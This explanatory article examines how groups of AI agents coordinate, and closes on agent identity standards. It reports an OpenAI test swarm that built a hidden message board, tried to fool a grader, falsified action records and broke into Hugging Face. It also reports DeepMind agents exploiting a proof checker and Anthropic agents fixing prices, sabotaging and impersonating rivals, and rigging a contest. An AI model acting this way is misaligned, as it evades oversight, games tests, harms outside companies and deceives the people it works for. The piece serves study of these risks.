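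On 8 February, Moltbook made new identities slightly harder to use by limiting newcomers to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. New agents' average activity on their first day fell by 88%, mostly because they commented less. The limit works like the dues that Friedman and Resnick proposed for newcomers, but a day's wait is a small burden for someone who can register thousands of accounts at once. Enforcement was also loose, as new agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day.

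Most agents also had little reason to form a group, since nothing they did on Moltbook depended on a particular partner. Thousands of them did create cryptocurrency tokens, which an agent could do by posting a short line of code. Going by Zerhoudi and colleagues' figures, such posts made up about 40% of everything on the site. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when there is an incentive, but each agent could create its tokens without relying on any other.

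## The OpenAI swarm of July 2026: a group formed without permission

Unlike Moltbook's agents, the agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 had a strong reason to cooperate but were not allowed to communicate. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and it meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them nevertheless found one another on an improvised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and formed teams. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

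The fullest account comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, working with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions.

### A request for help

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the flaws can't be used this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Few agents gave up, and some had budgets that let them run for days.

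All the agents downloaded software through the same internal service, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on the service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Flaws in the service also gave the agents a way to reach the internet.

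Nobody selected the members, but they were not a random sample. Will Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Members therefore shared an aim before they communicated.

Within hours, the agents could work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and believed that a grader would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool this check, although OpenAI's version didn't include it and they could have passed by handing in the flag.

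The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this search, looking for information about the grader. They used previously unknown flaws in the company's software and login details left exposed online to get into its servers and copy some private data. Some agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions to mislead the grader they imagined.

### Handles, mailboxes and replies

The agents chose their own handles, often based on their tasks. The agent that opened the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack and its task number. Several agents could have the same task, so 23619B and 23619E each added a letter to tell themselves apart. Other agents could see from these handles what the holders were working on, and agents with identical tasks often teamed up.

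Anyone could post under any handle, and METR at first doubted that each handle belonged to a single agent. After tracing messages back to the transcripts, it concluded that most did, although agents sometimes misidentified one another.

| Entries on the board, 7 to 13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
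| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

At least 24,778 messages were replies to or from a named agent, and METR thinks this is a large undercount. In a typical exchange, one agent asked another to share a technique it seemed to have. The other answered that its technique was for a different program, but offered to review the first agent's work if it sent the details. On Moltbook, most comments got no reply. The main reason for the difference is probably that a reply in the swarm could help with the task, rather than that the agents were better.

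Conventions spread by imitation. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created the first mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, 23619E independently set one up because the main list had grown too long to read, and announced it on the board. Another agent first left a message there about five hours after that. Later, an agent looked into a third agent's mailbox and copied the idea for its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

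The board also made up for gaps in the agents' memories. The agents' machines sometimes restarted, which erased an agent's recent memory but left its messages on the board. Agents began to save their notes there, and one found messages it did not remember sending. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages, but METR saw none succeed, so the board was a fairly reliable record of who had posted what, as long as the handles were genuine.

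### A handover and a chain of command

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, and it asked for the older agent's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent its findings in several parts.

The newcomer referred to PHASEONE10841 as its predecessor. It read in the notes that somebody had already inspected one piece of code, so it decided not to inspect the code itself. This is trust in the strict sense, since it relied on another agent's word instead of checking. It knew only that agent's handle, their shared task and the notes.

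The successor became the board's most active organiser. While it was running, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators. One of them, JAN183411, was the first to run its own commands on the company's servers.

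To avoid getting in each other's way, agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP and named an "owner" for each shared resource. In one team, agent B owned a file that the whole team needed. The file disappeared and B did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy, but only B was allowed to replace the file. D looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and, when nobody vetoed, replaced the file. When B came back, it thanked D.

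Other cases went worse. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found its work overwritten despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that had ignored requests to pause and was blocking the others' work. The group could only complain, because it had no way to exclude a member.

The weakest point was that one agent accepted permission from another that had no more authority than it did. The first agent had stopped before attacking Hugging Face because it recognised that it had no authorisation to harm a real company. The other agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

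A few agents did refuse. Some left the board after reading about the break-in. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. Between three and six agents considered alerting humans, but none did, unlike some of the agents in the next section.

### Risks for the collective

An agent sometimes had to risk its own run to learn something about the test. The successor of PHASEONE10841 appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into volunteering. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Early on 9 July, another volunteer had announced an experiment that might crash its machine for good, and never posted again. Other agents warned the board not to repeat the experiment.

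An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent reminded it that it had already spoiled its own chances, said that the result would save hundreds, and asked it to keep its word. KAM1196A reasoned that fairness was a reason to go ahead, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

How much these agents gave up depends on what they thought their chances were. Suppose an agent expects to pass its test with probability *p*, and that volunteering destroys this chance but raises the chances of *N* other agents by *d* each. An agent that cares only about its own result loses by volunteering unless *p* is zero. An agent that counts everybody's result equally volunteers whenever

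*N* × *d* > *p*.

If 300 others each gain one percentage point, the left side is 3, so even an agent certain to pass should volunteer.

Many of the volunteers put *p* close to zero, because they had already seen the flag in a way they thought would disqualify them. One agent had a very large budget left but reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Such agents had little to lose, so their choices are weak evidence of altruism.

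Agent 49903, which had more to lose, behaved differently. It had invented a way for an agent to report on the grader after finishing, which helped the others but not that agent. When its own turn came, it thought it already had the right answer and estimated that the experiment had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its submission, so it deleted the experiment minutes before finishing. Others did set up such reports, at some risk to themselves, knowing they would never see the results.

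METR noticed little free-riding, by which it means agents that work only on their own task while encouraging others to work for everyone. This finding is tentative because none of METR's twelve automated searches of the transcripts looked for free-riders, though one looked for agents that helped others without benefit to themselves. Agents also had little reason not to share, since posting a discovery took one message and had no downside for the agent that made it.

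### Signatures came last

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | The main board opens |
| 9 July, morning | PHASEONE10841 hands over its notes; its successor begins to assign work |
| 9 July, 21:13 | An agent creates the first mailbox |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the members stop running at the same moment |
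| 13 July, about 07:00 | An agent reports that it has impersonated another by accident |
| 13 July, 07:33 | An agent publishes the first public key |

For more than four days, the group had no way to check who had written a message. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had confused two handles, posted as somebody else and set off an action that nobody wanted. Another agent worried that the next case might be deliberate, reasoning, "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

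An agent called CDA23 then published a public key beside its handle and announced that future GO messages would need a signature. Others copied the method, and by the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, 90 of them from CDA23. The signed messages were well under 1% of everything the group had posted.

The keys proved only that two messages came from the same key holder. Only the first message that mentioned both tied a key to a handle, so an impostor who published a key under somebody else's handle first would have looked genuine. Some agents verified signatures, and one announced on the board that it had done so before it accepted an instruction. Another considered verifying a signature but ran the script it had received without doing so, then reported that it had acted on signed authorisation.

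The group could manage for so long without signatures because members could test most of what they exchanged, whoever sent it. When one agent reported a way into Hugging Face, hundreds switched to the attack only after another agent had reproduced it and posted the result. HOLD and GO commands can't be tested this way, because their value depends on who sent them. METR thinks that CDA23, itself a coordinator, introduced signing largely to protect these commands.

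Signing also came too late to show whether it would have kept the group together. Most members had stopped about 30 hours earlier, including all eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process stopped them, because none had mentioned a common deadline. The only impersonation METR describes was an accident, so nobody knows how the group would have coped with a deliberate impostor.

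### What came back after the wipe

The July board had a predecessor. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training on 12 May needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents that came across such notes added their own. Their heavy use of the service crashed it on 4 July, and OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July. The switch erased every message before the people leading the response realised that the board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had built two new boards. The one opened by PHASEONE10841 soon became the main one.

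The agents that built the July boards were new instances with no memory of the earlier board, and its text was gone, so only a habit in the model's weights could have carried over. The model behind most of the July activity was in training while the earlier board existed. The programmer Simon Willison dates the start of that training to 11 June. OpenAI's review found that, in rare cases, agents in training had used improvised channels to cooperate and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this made agents more likely to think of using the service as a message board. But the first agent to leave a note in May had no such example to follow, so a stuck agent can evidently come up with the idea by itself.

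The group did not survive the wipe. No member, message or agreement carried over from June to July, and only the practice returned. The July board had more continuity. PHASEONE10841 had a successor, and CDA23 was coordinating others on 13 July, after the earlier leaders had stopped. METR also found that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and picked up signing from messages left by agents they had never met. The board ended on 20 July, when OpenAI disabled the 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

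Other OpenAI agents did something similar on the open internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The agents had to look up information on the web and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The investigators think they were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, the posts began in May, and these agents also called themselves a "swarm". Some of them posed as the wiki's administrator. An agent on the July board could also have posed as a coordinator by using its handle at any time before the signatures.

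### How much the investigators could see

METR estimates that its data cover a little over 90% of the group's activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The data exclude the later period, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report and allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the published quotations are paraphrases. METR says these restrictions removed no information important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

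The larger weakness is that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran some of the agents in the incident. Many transcripts ran to millions of words. METR caught its AI assistants in several errors and found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. It saw no sign that the assistants lied, but could not rule it out. It also found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small, obvious tests, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to find.

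The counts of messages and signatures are the most reliable part of the account because they come from the board itself, while the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did are the least reliable.

### Why they cooperated

A shared goal explains much of why the agents joined the attack. METR had an AI assistant classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour, and each agent could be assigned more than one motive.

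| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

These labels, which METR did not check in detail, suggest that most of the agents expected to gain from the attack themselves. A trick that fooled the grader would have worked for all of them, so they had as little reason to mislead one another as the players of the naming game. But each agent could still have let the others do the work, and a shared goal does not explain why agents with nothing left to gain kept helping.

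Reciprocity doesn't explain that either. A few agents made open trades, such as two that agreed to watch over each other's programs, but METR calls these trades a very small minority. An agent that passed on its findings just before its budget ran out couldn't expect anything in return. According to game theory, cooperation over repeated meetings should break down in a known last round, but PHASEONE10841 and others used their last rounds to pass on what they knew.

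Most of the agents were also copies of one another, with about 95% running on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They understood each other's clipped messages immediately, which METR thinks may be because they had the same model and similar tasks. Copies that expect one another to make the same choice have a reason to cooperate, but none of the agents mentioned this in the reasoning that METR published. In the experiments on copies described earlier, telling models that they faced themselves sometimes made them less cooperative.

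The best-supported explanation is training. OpenAI says it trained the internal model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. In this training, an agent can start helpers, divide a job among them and exchange messages with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was missing. It reviewed one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave a similar description of the company's approach, in which models train alongside other agents and pursue goals together.

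An agent trained to carry out a coordinator's assignments would probably also accept one from a stranger on a message board. This fits how the agents obeyed HOLD and GO and showed no interest in who was giving the orders. It isn't proof, because neither OpenAI nor METR compared the model with a version that lacked the training. Anderson cites a UK AI Security Institute report that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs, using public code repositories. Anderson would find this less worrying if it too came from training to work with helpers than if models had learned to band together as a general way of getting results.

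How the agents saw themselves may have added to the effect. Some wrote of a "swarm", a "collective" or "peers", and KAM1196A reasoned, "We should obey collective." A model picks up its role partly from the text it reads. An agent that read hundreds of messages addressed to a swarm might start to act as a member and write in the same style, drawing in the next reader. This is plausible because the experiments described earlier found that training a model to identify with its weights, goals or preferences changed which agents it called itself. But nobody has tested it on this group. Researchers could show two sets of agents the same requests, using the word "swarm" for one set and "other users" for the other, and compare how many comply. They could also check the transcripts to see whether agents used the word before they began to take risks for others or only afterwards.

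In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls this kind of talk misleading. He first described a swarm as a way of keeping prompts short, in which one program passes each step of a job to a new one. Readers objected that OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and no manager. On 1 September he added a correction, accepting that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents.

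Newport's other argument still holds after the correction. The text a model writes before it acts does not always reflect what led to the action. A model is also more likely to write like the AIs in science fiction when a prompt reminds it that it is an AI. Both points weaken the evidence that the agents acted out of loyalty or self-sacrifice, because that evidence is mostly such text. But the agents did post the messages on the board and carry out the handover, whatever their motives and whether or not the word "predecessor" meant anything to the agent that used it. One of Newport's readers added that talk of beliefs is useful when it predicts behavior. If the agents had not believed that a grader read their transcripts, they would presumably not have spent days trying to fool it.

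Newport blames OpenAI for running such systems unsupervised, and the company's own tests give him some support. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

### What follows for groups of agents

One of four lessons Anderson draws from this incident and others is that a group of safe agents can be unsafe, because it can have abilities and habits that none of its members has alone. The July agents fit this only partly, since most were already trying to cheat when they found the board. But some reasoned that they should continue because "peers" were doing it, and more than 90% of those that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

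Anderson also warns that whatever leads one copy of a model astray is likely to mislead the others, so he recommends monitors that run on a different model, ideally one from a different model family. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents also ran on Sol, and the rest ran on a different model.

More speculatively, Anderson expects rogue groups to become more ambitious than the agents that form them, because agents with large goals need more help and because every attempt to remove such groups spares the most persistent ones. Agents revived the practice after the wipe of 6 July, but they still wanted only a passing score, and he concedes that this group never moved on to larger goals.

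OpenAI says its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with, and that it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Anderson sees a danger in overdoing this. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten its rivals in a simulated vending business. This behaviour disappeared after Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of a later model. Companies also have good reason to keep training agents to cooperate. In September, according to Understanding AI, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together, with permission, to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

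## Open forums at Google DeepMind and Anthropic: agents policing and fighting one another

The agents in the July swarm had to improvise a message board, and most of those that found it were already trying to cheat. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind openly gave their agents a forum and told them not to cheat. The researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates, but *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) mostly describes how the group split.

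The 100 agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, which described them as researchers at a scientific conference. They had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, from easy exercises to unsolved problems, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that the grading program accepted. They could also send complaints to the organisers. Their instructions warned that any attempt to get around the checks would earn no credit.

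### Thirty-four problems in 27 minutes

The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grading program. Prover-theta's fake proofs went into the library, where agents looking for good techniques learned the trick. Others learned it through private messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems. Clark (2026) gives the size of each faction in *Import AI 472*.

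| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the cheat and ignored the rule against it |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and opposed those who did |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

The first accepted proof closed a problem for everybody else, so a fake could make an honest agent's unfinished work on that problem worthless. Suppose an honest agent finishes a problem before anyone else claims it with probability *s*, and the organisers catch a cheat with probability *d*. A cheat who is caught gets nothing, but neither does an honest agent who comes too late. An agent that cares only about credit therefore does better by cheating if

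1 − *d* > *s*.

If *s* is 0.5, the organisers must catch cheating more than half the time to deter it. If *s* falls to 0.1, they must catch it more than 90% of the time. The exploiters lowered *s* by emptying the pool of problems. They also lowered other agents' estimates of *d*, because they went unpunished while their fake proofs stayed in the library. According to tbreak, prover-mu had feared losing credit but started cheating after concluding that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-nu tried to compete with honest mathematics, but started cheating too after losing problems to the exploiters.

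### What the whistleblowers did

Prover-beta inspected the library after losing a difficult problem and found the fakes. It told three peers that they had been "swindled", filed complaints asking the organisers to disqualify the cheats, and wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored the contest's integrity. Prover-rho tested the trick privately, declined to use it and reported it. It also posted a warning on the public board calling the conference a sham, then quit.

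Several whistleblowers suggested better ways to check proofs. So did some agents that had cheated, including prover-zeta, which had described cheating as an ethical dilemma before doing it.

None of this saved any of the problems. When prover-rho posted its warning, it reported that they were all already gone. Agents could warn others, but Kumari (2026) points out in *Can AI agents police each other?* that they could not remove a fake proof, block its author, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. The organisers read the complaints only after the run.

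Still, 24 of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating opposed it, whereas no agent in the July swarm is known to have alerted a human. One reason may be that the July agents had nothing to lose from one another's tricks, while each fake proof at DeepMind took a problem away from honest agents. DeepMind's agents also ran on a different model, could point to a plain rule, had an official place to complain, and had not found the forum by looking for ways to cheat. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most. The researchers saw the split among DeepMind's agents again in independent runs.

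One whistleblower, prover-phi, suspected that the organisers had planted the unsolved problems to test the agents' honesty. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* calls this a correct guess, but also reports that nobody had set out to test for cheating. The suspicion weakens the evidence a little, because an agent that thinks it is being tested has a reason to look honest.

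### Did the agents remember who had cheated?

The whistleblowers could identify some of the cheats, because they asked the organisers to disqualify them. But the news accounts of the study describe no agent that kept a list of cheats, refused to work with one or warned newcomers about one by name. In the notes they do describe, prover-theta saved the trick for future runs and prover-rho saved a description of the flaw. Prover-beta's boycott hurt the whole conference, including the 62 agents that had noticed nothing.

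With the problems gone, the agents also had few chances left to refuse to work with a cheat. The study therefore cannot show whether they would have shunned the cheats if they had needed to work with them again.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether models can work out which of their sources is lying. An agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent, but the reports overlap, so the liar eventually contradicts the others. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Mythos 5's route decisions stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

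A whistleblower also needs the others to believe it when it contradicts what they all seem to think. Anthropic tested this by dividing facts among four agents so that the facts they all knew favored the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Anthropic notes that making agents more sceptical would help against liars but could make them ignore a lone member that is right.

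### Ostrom's principles

Paglieri and colleagues explain the whistleblowers' failure with the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She studied resources that many people use and anyone can overuse, such as fishing grounds and irrigation water. She found groups of users that had long prevented overuse by themselves, which many scholars had presumed impossible. Their specific rules varied too much to explain their success, so she summed up the more general features they shared in eight principles, which appear in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*. Six of them apply directly to the swarm.

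| Principle | Did DeepMind's swarm have it? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource | Yes. The organisers chose the 100 members. |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | No. A fake proof earned the same credit as a real one. |
| A say in the rules for those who live under them | No. Agents could only suggest changes. |
| Monitoring by the users, or by people answerable to them | Partly. Anyone could inspect the library, but nobody had the job of doing so. |
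| Graduated sanctions, which start low and rise with repeated offences | No. The only penalty was a threat that nobody carried out. |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No. Nobody read the complaints during the run. |

The other two principles are that outside authorities accept the group's right to organise, and that groups within a larger system govern themselves in layers.

A later review of more than 100 studies that tested the principles found that about two thirds supported them. Ostrom's team also looked for the harsh rule of game theory, under which one defection ends cooperation for good, and found no group of users that followed it. Real groups punish lightly at first, so a member that made a mistake can stay. Prover-beta's refusal to work until everything was put right is closer to the harsh rule.

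Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents could tell right from wrong but had no means of acting on it. They propose adding graduated sanctions, ways to resolve disputes and a say in the rules. They also recommend communication channels that humans and agents can both inspect. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they argue against removing the channels because agents would then build hidden ones. The July swarm supports this argument, but the open library also spread the cheat faster than anyone reading along could have reacted.

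Ostrom's principles do not transfer perfectly, because a library is not used up like a stock of fish. But it can fill with false entries, and every accepted file entered DeepMind's library without further review. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes stricter rules for shared memory, though the design still needs testing. The rules would determine who may turn a note into common knowledge, what evidence the note needs, and how the group records objections.

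### Would agents use the power to punish?

When Ostrom and her colleagues let people pay to fine one another in a laboratory game, the cost of the fines used up much of what they gained by cooperating. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines did much better, reaching 90% of the best possible result. Language models seem to respond differently to fines. In the public goods game from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the option to fine did not make them more cooperative, while it raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens.

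Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested agents that could write their own rules. Five agents share a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish per round. Any agent can propose a law, written as a short program, that might limit catches or fine or expel an agent. Software tries out the law and shows the voters its effects. If a majority approves, the law is enforced automatically in every later round. Rehm ran the simulation five times with each of eight models.

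When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them. After a correction for the number of comparisons, this difference could still be due to chance. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

The agents proposed expelling members to save the rest, but seldom agreed to it. Laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 16.9% of all proposals, and 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then put one such law to further votes and changed only its timing. It received 8% approval when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% when it would expel someone only in a future crisis. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, only 15% of runs succeeded.

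These laws mostly concerned agents that had done nothing wrong, so voters might be more willing to expel a cheat. But the results suggest that a group should agree on its penalties before it knows who will face them. DeepMind's agents would have needed to agree on such rules before 12:15, because 27 minutes left little time to debate and vote.

Penalties may also deter agents less than they deter people. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, points out that an agent that doesn't remember its punishment learns little from it, and that losing its reputation matters little to it. Sanctions should therefore also limit the damage an agent can do, for example by suspending its right to add entries. The proposal includes a separate quarantine for agents that are broken rather than dishonest. It would also give newcomers less influence, hide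 votes until everyone has voted, and reward members who dissent and later turn out to be right.

### When one agent's success costs the others nothing

In DeepMind's swarm, the agents all competed for credit for the same problems. Anthropic also set up a group whose members had little to compete over. It asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them had the same instructions and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid.

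Anthropic compared the group with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. The comparison was uneven because the group processed about four times as much text.

| Claude Mythos Preview | Group with a forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Text processed | 27 million tokens | 6.5 million tokens |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | about 10 | about 3 |

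The group's advantage is smaller than it looks. About half of its findings lay outside the core code, which the separate agents had been told to search. Counting only the core code, the group found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The methods had only 12 findings in common, so it would make sense to use both. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw. A group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

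The agents did not need to trust one another much, because one agent's missed flaw did not spoil another's work, and peer review and the final judge caught false reports. Anthropic doesn't say how much the peer review contributed.

Working together was harder when agents depended on one another's code. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Groups of 80 proposed 876 changes to the shared code when running on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 on Opus 4.6, but few made it into the game because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents fixed roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

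Agents can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's prices to the penny on the public listings. All of them earned more if nobody started a price war. When agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and could not talk to each other, each tried to push its own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

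### Three agents and one server

Anthropic then gave agents incompatible goals. Three instances of the same model had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' software, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's guard program would leave it alone. A group that recognises its members by what their programs report has no protection against this kind of impersonation.

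The agents were copies of one model, but the argument that copies should cooperate did not apply to them. It holds only for copies that face the same choice with the same aims, and here each agent had instructions that the others could only obstruct.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 had worked together without this conflict when they looked for security flaws, so the models alone do not explain the fighting. In the rewriting task their goals clashed, but they also had no forum and did not know at first why anyone else was on the server. Anthropic did not run that task with a forum, so it is unclear how much of the fighting an introduction would have prevented.

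How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. Opus 4.8 agents mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, although in some of these an agent first locked out its rivals, then let them back in. In successful truces, agents often wrote apologies, removed their harmful code, explained their conflicting instructions and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a disguised background program.

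Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute themselves with a contest to see which programming language made the program run best. This gave them a quick way to resolve disputes, which DeepMind's swarm had lacked, and the losers accepted the result. But the agent using Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor Rust, and had reminded itself not to get caught doing this. The losers also gave up the task their users had set them, and those users had no say in the agreement.

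## Identity systems for agents: proving who is acting and what it will do

One agent on Anthropic's server planned to pass its program off as a rival's. A company that accepts orders or requests from outside agents risks the same deception, with money and private records at stake. Its own agents may never have met the outside agent, so they need proof of its identity that they can check immediately.

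### Why human proofs of identity fail

People prove who they are with their body, a device such as a phone, or a secret such as a password. Otsuka and colleagues explain why none of these works well for an agent. An agent has no body, and it has no device of its own because its operator can move it to another machine or run it on hundreds at once. It can hold a secret, but anyone who copies its files gets the secret too. Unlike a missing phone, which its owner soon notices, a copied secret may go unnoticed by the operator because the original still works.

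Some computers contain a protected chip that signs messages without releasing the key, so a thief would need the machine itself to sign with that key. But an operator can buy ten such machines and run the same agent on each, so the chip can't be used to prove that only one copy exists.

Standards bodies mostly treat an agent like any other running program. They certify it for a short time and link it to the person or organisation it works for.

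### Four things to prove

The word "identity" covers four separate claims about an agent:

- Its controller is the person or organisation that runs it and can answer for any damage.
- Its configuration is the model, the tools and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) now in use.
- Continuity means that this is the agent the partner dealt with before.
- Its record is how it has behaved towards others.

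A credential can prove one fact about an agent, such as who controls it, and leave others open, such as which model it runs. If a supplier moves its agent to a cheaper model, the controller and the name stay the same, but the agent's track record describes the old model's conduct. *SoulAuth* (2026), a proposal for long-lasting agent identities, would keep this agent under one identity but would not determine whether it still had "the same mind".

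SPIFFE is an existing standard that gives each running program an identifier made up of its organisation's domain and a path. Before issuing a program a short-lived certificate, SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, checks details such as which user account started the program and which package of code it came from. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get another program's certificate just by requesting it.

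OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token that lists what it may do. The OpenID Foundation proposes "on-behalf-of" tokens for agents, which name the user and the agent separately, so a service can see who is acting and for whom. Newer tokens also require the agent to sign each request with a key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

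Google's A2A protocol, a common format for messages between agents, has each agent publish a card with its name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card to prove that nobody has altered it. But publishers write their own cards, and nobody else vouches for the contents.

| Standard | Controller | Configuration | Continuity | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | The organisation that issued the certificate | No | Of a named program, whatever model it uses | No |
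| OAuth, on-behalf-of token | The user who gave permission | No | Only while the permission lasts | No |
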